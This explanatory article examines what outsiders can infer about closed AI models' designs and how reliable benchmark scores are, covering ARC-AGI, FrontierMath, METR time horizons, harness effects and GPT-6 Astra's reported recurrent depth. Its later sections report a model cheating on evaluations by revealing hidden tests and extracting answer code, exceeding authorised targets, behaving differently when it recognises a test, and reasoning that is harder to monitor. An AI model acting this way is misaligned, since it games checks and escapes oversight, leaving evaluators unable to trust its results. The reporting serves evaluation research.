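In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o1-preview scored 18% on the semi-private set, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5% for GPT-4o. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, o1-preview and Claude both scored about 21%, but o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per puzzle, compared with 0.3 for Claude. ARC Prize considered these results modest compared with o1's performance in maths and programming contests. ARC Prize guessed that o1 searched or backtracked through its reasoning while answering, perhaps with a second component judging its progress.

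The same post contains a reason for caution about such guesses. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 small programs for each puzzle and checked them against the example grids. His system scored 43%, although GPT-4o scored under 10% when ARC Prize asked it for the answers directly. The system's accuracy also rose in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, much as o1's did in OpenAI's charts. Nobody could have told from the score and the curve alone that the system used an ordinary model.

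### Did o3 search through possible solutions?

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on its semi-private set of puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which ARC Prize described as 172 times as much compute. OpenAI said it had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

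Chollet argued that older language models mostly retrieve and apply memorised patterns, and that making them larger had barely helped on his puzzles, which require combining existing knowledge into something new. He inferred that o3 searched through possible chains of thought while answering, presumably guided by an evaluator model, much as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero searches through moves. DeepSeek tried this kind of guided tree search while developing R1 but could not get it to work.

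Chollet said he was speculating, but he thought such a search explained why o3 could use tens of millions of tokens on a single puzzle. Willison found this explanation convincing enough to doubt whether o3 still counted as a language model.

ARC Prize published enough figures to check this. The last column below divides the total number of tokens by the number of samples.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per sample |
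|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 55,800 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 55,700 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,300 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,200 |

o3's two runs on the semi-private set used almost the same number of tokens per sample, as they would if o3 made separate attempts at each puzzle and the larger run made more of them. Separate attempts would also account for the tens of millions of tokens, since 1,024 attempts at 55,700 tokens each come to 57 million. A search that compared partial solutions across all 1,024 samples and abandoned the weak ones would probably have lowered the average, because abandoned attempts are shorter.

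However, the token counts don't rule out a search inside each sample. If o3 ran a small tree search that used about 55,700 tokens, and OpenAI repeated that search 1,024 times, the totals would be the same.

The public set doesn't fit either account well. Its average tokens per sample halves in the larger run, but making more separate attempts at the same puzzles should not make each attempt shorter. If the larger run had used 512 samples per puzzle instead of the 1,024 that ARC Prize lists, the average would be about 46,400 tokens and the discrepancy would almost disappear. That is only a guess, and stopping early on easy puzzles would also have lowered the average.

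It is also unclear how OpenAI chose its answers from so many attempts. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* assumes that OpenAI took the most common answer. But OpenAI had used a learned scoring function to rank o1's 1,000 answers to each AIME problem, and it could have done something similar here. That would involve an evaluator model, as Chollet supposed, but the model would have scored finished attempts instead of steering unfinished ones.

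The cost figures are less reliable than the token counts because OpenAI had not set a price for o3 at the time. ARC Prize has since changed its assumed price twice and now uses $80 per million tokens, which puts the six-sample run on the semi-private set at $2,680. One row of its table still implies a price of about $600 per million, apparently left over from an earlier revision. At that price, the same run would have cost about $20,000, twice the leaderboard's limit.

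### What OpenAI's staff said

Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, described something simpler than Chollet did. He said that the o models were still "just" large language models with reinforcement learning, and credited o3's gains over o1 to more reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. McAleese was in a position to know, so his remark is better evidence against a guided search than the token counts are. It does not explain how OpenAI chose among the samples in ARC Prize's test.

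Comparisons with AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, may have encouraged the idea that o1 runs a search. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* introduces o1 as a merger of language models with "AlphaGo-style deep reinforcement learning", and mentions its backtracking. But AlphaGo both learned by reinforcement learning and searched through possible moves during play, and a model could learn the same way without searching. Backtracking doesn't require a tree search either, because a model can write that an approach has failed and try another within a single chain, as R1-Zero did.

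Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, reached opposite conclusions about o1 from much the same public evidence. He first inferred that OpenAI had rewarded individual reasoning steps in training and that o1 used a shallow search when answering. He later argued in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) that one long chain of reasoning and a great deal of reinforcement learning would be enough to explain o1. His team had seen a model start writing phrases such as "wait, let me check that" after a long training run that rewarded only final results.

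Lambert also showed how OpenAI could have drawn its chart of accuracy against test-time compute without any search. A researcher asks the model each question many times, groups the responses by length, and calculates each group's accuracy. If longer responses to the same question are more often correct, accuracy rises with compute, even though nobody set the amount of compute in advance.

A reader of Lambert's essay suggested that OpenAI might use a mixed method, searching during training, rewriting the results as a single chain of reasoning that starts badly and then changes course, and training the model to write such chains. The finished model would then answer without searching.

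### The o3 that customers received

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it again. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, well below the preview's 75.7%. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model that used less test-time compute than the preview. OpenAI had also tuned the new model for chat and other products and added image input, but had not trained it directly on the puzzles.

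There were too many differences to tell from the lower score how much any one of them mattered. Outsiders could not run further experiments to test Chollet's inference because they could no longer use the model it was about.

ARC Prize could not get a reliable score for o3 at the high setting because the model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 semi-private puzzles. It got about 30 of those right (82%), so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, depending on the missing answers. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier puzzles.

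ARC Prize found that o3's longer responses were more likely to be wrong, presumably because hard puzzles take longer. This pattern also complicates Lambert's explanation of OpenAI's chart, because sorting all the responses by length would make accuracy appear to fall as compute rises. Lambert's method works only if each group contains enough responses to every question, as he specified.

ARC Prize still suspected that o3 did more than write an ordinary chain of thought, because systems that write a single chain had tended to level off around 30%. It suggested that o3 might use better sampling or optimisation, but called this speculative too. Scores for earlier systems are weak evidence of a limit on the whole approach, since a later model may write much better chains.

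### What speed reveals about size

The speed of a model's replies gives outsiders some information about its size. To produce a token, the chips must read from memory every weight the model uses for that token. A model cannot write faster than its chips can do this, so

s ≤ B / (N × b)

- s is the number of tokens per second that one user receives.
- B is the combined memory bandwidth of the chips running the model, in bytes per second.
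- N is the number of active weights, meaning those the model uses for each token.
- b is the number of bytes each weight takes up.

Suppose a developer runs a model on eight chips that can each read 4 trillion bytes per second, or 32 trillion in total. If the model has 200 billion active weights of one byte each, the chips need at least 1/160 of a second to read them for each token, so a user gets at most 160 tokens per second. Each reading can serve many users at once, but that doesn't raise the limit for any one user.

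An outsider can run the calculation backwards. If the same eight chips deliver 100 tokens per second, the model has at most 32 trillion / 100, or 320 billion, active weights. But the outsider has to guess the hardware and the storage format. With 16 chips the maximum would be 640 billion, and with two bytes per weight on eight chips it would be 160 billion. The formula also doesn't count the weights that the model leaves unused for a given token, which are the great majority in DeepSeek-V3.

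A technique called speculative decoding breaks even this limit. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This works because a language model can compute probabilities for several positions at once when it already has a draft of the text. It keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects. If each pass yields k tokens on average, the limit becomes

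s ≤ k × B / (N × b)

If k is 3, the 200-billion-weight model could reach almost 480 tokens per second, and a measured speed of 100 tokens per second would allow up to 960 billion active weights instead of 320 billion. Customers cannot see k, so speed alone doesn't set a firm upper limit on size.

Speed also depends on how a developer chooses to run a model. Epoch AI estimates that the speed at which a company can serve a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights. A company can run a larger model on more chips, but network delays between the chips limit the benefit. By this rule, a model that runs half as fast as another is about four times as large, whereas the simple formula would suggest twice as large on identical hardware. ARC Prize found that o4-mini wrote faster at its low reasoning setting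 than at medium or high, but could not establish why.

ARC Prize lists 1.3 minutes per puzzle for the preview of o3 with six samples. If OpenAI ran the six at the same time, and each was a single chain of 55,800 tokens, the model generated more than 700 tokens per second in each chain. By the formula, no model with more than about 45 billion active weights could do that on the eight chips in the example without speculative decoding. The larger run, with 1,024 samples, took 13.8 minutes per puzzle, which gives only 67 tokens per second in each chain if all the samples ran at the same time.

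The 1.3 minutes may be an average over many puzzles run at once, in which case it doesn't measure the speed of a single chain. Or each sample may have consisted of several shorter chains generated in parallel, which would be evidence against the simplest account of o3.

### Estimates of size

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated GPT-4o's size from its speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. The older GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30 per million. Erdil used an Epoch model of serving costs to work out how large a model a company could offer at GPT-4o's speed and price, assuming that each Nvidia H200 chip cost $3 an hour. He concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of the size of the original GPT-4, which he took to have 1.8 trillion parameters.

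That gives about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o. Erdil warned that the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so the range is roughly 100 billion to 400 billion. An error in the GPT-4 figure would also make this estimate wrong.

Erdil's estimate of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depends even more on business assumptions. Sonnet ran at about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million output tokens. Erdil thought a very well-optimised system might serve even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. He settled on a much smaller size for Sonnet mainly because he assumed Anthropic charged well above its costs. If Anthropic was accepting thin margins to win customers, Sonnet could have been considerably larger.

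The evidence that GPT-4o is smaller than GPT-4 is stronger than the evidence for either model's parameter count. GPT-4o was faster and cheaper, as one would expect of a much smaller model, and OpenAI served both. Better chips or speculative decoding could explain part of the change, but Erdil's model would have to be badly wrong for GPT-4o to be as large as GPT-4.

### Estimates of training compute

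Outsiders estimate training compute from evidence such as reports about data centres and company spending. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI used a third-party estimate and its own analysis of satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and that the training run lasted 90 to 165 days. The ends of each range are 10th and 90th percentiles, so Epoch considers it 80% likely that the true value lies between them.

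Multiplying the two low values gives 86 million chip-hours, and the two high values give 396 million. At Epoch's rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the cost could be from $130 million to about $1.2 billion. Those extremes are unlikely, because the three quantities would have to all be low or all be high.

Epoch estimates that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. It also estimates that reasoning training for o1, o3 and their smaller versions added between 1% and 30% to the compute of the base model. Ord's figure of about 1% is at the bottom of this range, and DeepSeek's cost ratio of about 5% for R1 is within it. The range is too wide to show whether reasoning training was a minor or a substantial expense for OpenAI.

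Epoch AI is more confident that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, calling this very likely in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers had usually used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Epoch estimates that the methods behind reasoning models let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance.

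In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training could match a model with $200 million of pretraining. OpenAI was under pressure to release something quickly, and Epoch thinks it therefore put as much reasoning training as it could into a smaller model. This account is plausible, but Epoch inferred it from market conditions and general trends, not from a record of the training run.

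The dollar amounts are rough. According to a note to the same essay, GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, at around $500 million, which is hard to reconcile with the $200 million figure. The comparison also covers only the final training run. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5 once its experiments are included. If a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training data, it isn't obvious whether that model's compute should count too.

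Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's figure of more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra fits that forecast, but outsiders cannot confirm the forecast without knowing how long the run lasted.

Where developers provide too little information, Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of some language models from their benchmark scores. This works if models with similar scores took similar amounts of compute to train. Epoch estimates that reasoning methods can replace about nine-tenths of pretraining, so a compute estimate that ignored them could be nearly ten times too high. A compute figure derived from scores also cannot be used as independent evidence that more compute produced those scores.

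### Timing long prompts

Outsiders can sometimes learn more about a closed model's design by changing one thing at a time. In 2026, Epoch AI sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to several models and timed how long each took to produce a first word. It switched reasoning off for the main comparison, shuffled the order of the prompts, and altered each prompt so that the developer's software could not reuse earlier processing of the main text.

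The test depends on how models handle context. In the traditional design, full attention, the model relates each token to all the tokens before it. If a prompt doubles in length, the number of these comparisons roughly quadruples. Other designs limit the comparisons or use a cheaper calculation, so the work grows more nearly in proportion to length. Epoch fitted this curve to the delays:

delay = α + βx + γx²

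Here x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens, α is a fixed delay, β measures the delay that grows in proportion to length, and γ measures the delay that grows with the square of length. The intervals come from a second fit to the same measurements.

| Model | Best estimate of γ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.6 | 8.6 to 16.2 |
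| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

For the OpenAI models, γ is clearly above zero. Adding 10,000 tokens to a 100,000-token prompt delayed GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.14 seconds, but adding them to a million-token prompt delayed it by 0.32 seconds. Claude Sonnet 5's extra delay was 0.13 seconds in both cases.

Epoch infers that OpenAI and Anthropic designed their models to process long prompts very differently. The evidence is strong for Sonnet but not for Opus, whose interval includes both zero and the best estimate for GPT-5.6 Terra.

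Even for Sonnet, the timings do not identify Anthropic's design, because any of several designs would flatten the curve. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use full attention in only a quarter of their layers. Other models make each token attend to a selection of earlier tokens, or only to recent ones.

Epoch also found that γ was 59% lower for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol than for the older GPT-6 Sol, but the delay on the shortest prompts was 77% higher. Faster chips alone should have reduced both, so OpenAI probably changed either the model or the way it processes prompts.

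### What shorter reasoning traces suggest

The length and organisation of reasoning traces are another clue. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, obtained text that approximates the hidden reasoning of four closed models. For 80 competition maths problems, they split each trace into passages and arranged these as a tree, adding a branch wherever the model returned to an earlier stage. The table gives the median for each model. Depth is the number of the furthest stage reached, and width is the largest number of passages at any one stage.

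| Model | Passages | Width | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 136 | 28.5 | 13 |

Astra went through about as many stages as the other models but tried fewer alternatives. It often left out elementary steps, but not whole kinds of work such as planning or checking. On a chemistry question, Sol and Opus wrote how many electrons each type of atom contributes before adding them up, while Astra went straight to the sum 48 + 18 + 36.

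Astra's traces were also the least repetitive, judging by how little a standard compression program shrank them. Their shortness may partly explain this, because short texts generally compress less well than long ones.

These trees describe only how the text is organised. A model that writes one chain of reasoning and keeps returning to an earlier stage will produce a wide tree without running a search algorithm. Someone who saw only the branching could easily mistake it for the kind of search Chollet attributed to o3.

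Luo and colleagues cannot show that the text they obtained is the reasoning that produced the answers. On two open-weight models, they could compare the obtained text with the real traces, and it resembled them in wording and in its mix of activities. Astra's ordinary reasoning cannot be switched off, so they set it to the lowest level. Astra may therefore have done some of its work in text they did not have, which would make its traces look shorter than they were.

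Astra's traces, if they really are that short, could have several causes. OpenAI may have rewarded brevity in training, or the model may do more computation in its layers before writing each token. A larger model or a different architecture could account for that extra computation.

### Why tests exclude designs more easily than they identify them

Different designs can produce the same output, so evidence that fits one design may fit its rivals equally well. The effect of a piece of evidence E on the choice between designs A and B depends on how strongly each would lead one to expect it:

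odds after seeing E = odds before × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each of o3's samples was a single chain and that each contained a small tree search. Both designs could easily produce a constant number of tokens per sample, so finding closely matching averages barely changes the odds. The same evidence could count heavily against a search coordinated across all the samples. To use invented figures, if such a search had a 5% chance of producing averages that match so closely, and separate chains had a 90% chance, even odds would become 18 to 1 in favour of separate chains.

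An outside test is most useful when its result could rule out one of the proposed designs. Epoch's timings come close to ruling out an OpenAI model whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the prompt, but they cannot rule out designs that no one has thought to compare. Narrowing the possibilities to one usually takes information from the developer, as when OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released was not the model ARC Prize had first tested.

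## How far can outside test scores of closed models be trusted?

ARC Prize got different scores for o3 in December 2024 and April 2025 partly because OpenAI had changed the model. But a score can change severalfold even when the model stays the same. It also depends on the problems, the software around the model, how the tester counts cheating and how much hidden reasoning the model does.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

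In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of original and very difficult maths problems that it kept unpublished. GPT-4 and Gemini solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25%, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, Epoch revised its paper to thank OpenAI for its support.

A contractor who had worked on the problems complained in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many contributors had not known about the funding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch was still finalising, and for those it would get only the problem statements.

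Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement. The agreement allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch told only some of them. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

OpenAI could have misused its access by training on the problems, though Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement against that. Commenters on the post replied that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by testing many experimental models on it and keeping the design that scores best. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. o3 appeared only weeks after the benchmark, which gives the denial some support, but nobody outside the company could check it. Epoch's lead mathematician,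 Elliot Glazer, believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the o3 that customers could use and got about 10%. BusinessGhana quotes Epoch as saying that OpenAI's result may have differed because OpenAI used better software around the model, more test-time compute, or different problems. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

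The change in the problem set probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the later set still contained all 180, the same model under the same conditions would have scored about 16% (45 out of 290) even if it had failed every new problem.

OpenAI's explanations for the gap involved both compute and changes to the model. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said in December that the 25% came from aggressive test-time compute settings, according to Dataconomy (2025). OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's 10%. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had since made o3 cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology.

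These explanations are more convincing than memorisation, because o3 would probably have scored far above 25% if it had memorised the answers. Subtler use of the problems is harder to rule out. Customers have a simpler complaint, which is that OpenAI advertised a score that the model they received did not reach in an independent test.

### Errors in the problems

FrontierMath had another weakness that affected every developer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set.

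If all those errors had made the grader reject a correct answer, a perfect model could have scored no more than 58%. Some errors were probably milder, so the real ceiling was higher. o3's old scores may therefore be too low, and comparing them with scores on the corrected problems would exaggerate the progress since then.

Tier 4, the hardest part, now has only 43 problems, so each is worth more than two percentage points. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on it, which leaves almost no room to measure a better model.

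Keeping problems secret makes such errors harder to find. Mathematicians outside Epoch can check the 12 problems it has published, but if Epoch published all its problems, developers could train models on them before the models were tested.

### What the harness adds

The harness, the software around a model in a test, controls what the model can see and remember. It matters a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of turn-based games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it. Its score depends on how few actions it uses compared with people. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games because extra moves lower the score.

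GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI investigated the score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

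OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and replaced old parts of a long conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI says it trains its models to work this way and runs them this way in its products.

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with both the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model saves, and the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives the results on the semi-private games from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

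| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

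Astra scored almost the same at every setting with the adapter, but its score varied by 45 points with the Standard harness. There, it scored twice as high with reasoning set to "none" as with "low". One possible reason is that without private reasoning, Astra wrote more of its reasoning in its notes, which the harness kept.

Astra scored 62.7% when it played using the same minimal interface as every other model and had to manage its own memory. It scored 99.9% with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, a setup closer to what a customer gets. Neither is the model's "real" score. ARC Prize uses the first to compare companies and now reports both.

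Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, though Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage did the same. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

Other models may gain as much from a different harness. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with it, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Because the company is reporting on its own product, the figure needs independent confirmation.

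### How to count cheating

METR's time horizon shows how much a scoring rule can matter. The horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

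P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A strong model completes nearly all the short tasks, so the estimate of h depends heavily on a few long ones.

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

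| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have done the task honestly, which may be false. Counting it as success gives the model credit for programming when it has found a leak. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time human work.

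METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Because the independent test gave no clear answer, METR based that conclusion partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

Even the lowest estimate depends on METR catching the cheating, because any cheating it misses counts as a legitimate success. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning traces, and a tester who saw only the visible output would probably have caught less.

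### Reasoning that nobody asked for

To find out whether reasoning helps a model, testers often ask each question twice, once for an immediate answer and once with a request to think step by step. On an open-weight model, they can rule out written reasoning in the first answer by adding "Answer: (" after the question and reading off which option has the highest probability of coming next. On a closed model, they usually have to ask for a direct answer and trust the settings to prevent written reasoning.

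*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Chenhao Zhang, 2026) compares direct answers with answers given after visible reasoning in 15 open models and six closed ones, using questions such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. When asked for a direct answer, the closed models still produced hidden reasoning tokens on 51.7% to 100% of queries, depending on the model and the questions. In those cases, the comparison was between hidden reasoning alone and hidden plus visible reasoning. Visible reasoning never made a closed model significantly worse on a hard set of questions, but this doesn't show whether reasoning itself helps or hurts.

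Choosing the lowest reasoning setting stopped only some models from reasoning. Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced no reasoning tokens, but on the easier shape questions GPT-6 Astra still reasoned on 0.3% of calls and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22.8%. On the hard set, where reasoning was most likely to matter, those figures rose to 29% and 90%.

The names of settings are also unreliable. Zhang lists "low" as the lowest setting that Astra's API would accept, while ARC Prize reports results for "none".

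The same problem complicates another of Zhang's results. He gave each closed model its own earlier explanation, swapped the image for one that contradicted that explanation, and asked for the answer again. Claude Opus 5.5, Astra and Gemini 4 Argon mostly answered from the new image, while Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 mostly answered from their earlier explanations.

This difference may come from whether the models reasoned, as well as from how well they use images. Zhang ran the last three with reasoning off, while Claude reasoned on every call with a swapped image and Astra on 145 of 150 in the hard set. Astra ignored the swap on the five hard pairs where it did no reasoning. On an easier set, though, it followed the image in all 59 pairs where it did no reasoning, so hidden reasoning may not be the whole explanation. Gemini's API does not report how many reasoning tokens the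 model uses, so nobody outside Google can make the same check.

### What a tester needs to know

To show that one model is better than another, a tester needs to know the exact version of each and give both the same problems, tools, number of attempts and scoring rule. The models should also do a comparable amount of reasoning, which the tester should check by counting tokens. Cost is a poor substitute for that count. In Astra's runs with the Standard harness, the run with the best score was also the cheapest.

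Showing that a model *cannot* do something is harder, because a low score may come from the test. On FrontierMath, Epoch lets a model run Python code but forces it to submit an answer at 660,000 tokens and ends the attempt at one million, including the text the model reads. A model that fails may have lacked the ability or run out of tokens. Epoch publishes these limits, so readers can consider both explanations. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that system cards often give little detail about how developers got their results.

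A tester should also disclose who paid for the problems and who has seen them. If readers had known in December 2024 about OpenAI's access, they could have treated the 25% score as unconfirmed. Funding from a developer does not make a score wrong, and Epoch later published a result that embarrassed its funder.

### Why ability scores say little about safety

A low score can be reassuring if the tester tried hard to get a high one, since a model that can't plan an attack can't carry one out. METR concentrates on ability because it considers ability the more important limit on the risk that people lose control of current models. The most favourable harness is the right one for this purpose, even if it makes comparisons between companies unfair. Sol's score of 13.3% understated how well it could plan in an unfamiliar setting by a factor of nearly three.

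A high score doesn't settle whether a model is safe. It shows what the model can do when asked, but the danger also depends on what the model does unasked, what safeguards surround it and who can use it. Sol's cheating, for example, is evidence of what it does unasked, which none of its three time horizons measures.

Developers therefore test behaviour separately. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model facing a difficult or impossible task went beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. How much a result of zero shows depends on the number of cases. Zero in 100 independent trials is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which is a lot for a system that handles millions of tasks. The result also applies only to the version tested, not to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved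 because of problems with exceeding authorised targets.

A model that recognises a behaviour test may behave better during it, a problem that mostly doesn't affect maths tests. METR saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of any long-term goal, though he also said it was very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the settings researchers had tested.

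## What is known about the undisclosed design of GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-6 Astra, and a dispute about it began two days before the model came out. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had improved the model with recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth passes its intermediate results through some of the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so it does more of its reasoning in a form that nobody can read. OpenAI has confirmed some facts about Astra that fit the report, but it has not confirmed that it used the technique.

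### How strong is the evidence?

The system card is the strongest evidence, because OpenAI had no commercial reason to exaggerate what it admits there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's warning that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Davies and Bearman quote a passage more relevant to the design, in which OpenAI says that the set of tasks Astra can complete without any written reasoning "is greatly expanded". A looped design could explain both findings, but so could a larger model or different training. The card describes the training but not the architecture.

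OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closer to describing the design when he wrote on 2 September that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". The computation graph is the network of calculations that produces a token, and its depth is the longest chain of calculations that have to happen one after another. Outsiders can't work out Astra's depth from this because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's. Pachocki didn't mention loops either, and Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, points out that the statement could also describe a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

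The Information's report is weaker evidence because it relies on inside information that outsiders cannot check, but it is fairly specific. According to Trade The News, the report describes Astra repeatedly sending an internal representation through the same block, and OpenAI restricting this to keep the reasoning trace legible.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that Pachocki and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited its use of the looped architecture. If that paraphrase is accurate, they nearly confirmed that the design is looped. Raschka still called the design highly likely but unconfirmed, and Davies and Bearman wrote in their November review that OpenAI "has not categorically confirmed this".

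That review covers disclosures up to mid-October, so it omits GPT-6.2 Astra, released a month later. Pachocki had said OpenAI would share more details of Astra's architecture. He also wrote an essay about the release, *An Alien Mind*. *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, published by Tom's Hardware, calls the essay "nebulous".

Estimates of the number of loops are guesswork. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay published the day after The Information's report, suggests three or four. This estimate is based on Pachocki's statement and the plausible but unverified assumption that Astra has somewhat fewer distinct layers than GPT-4.

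### How recurrent depth works

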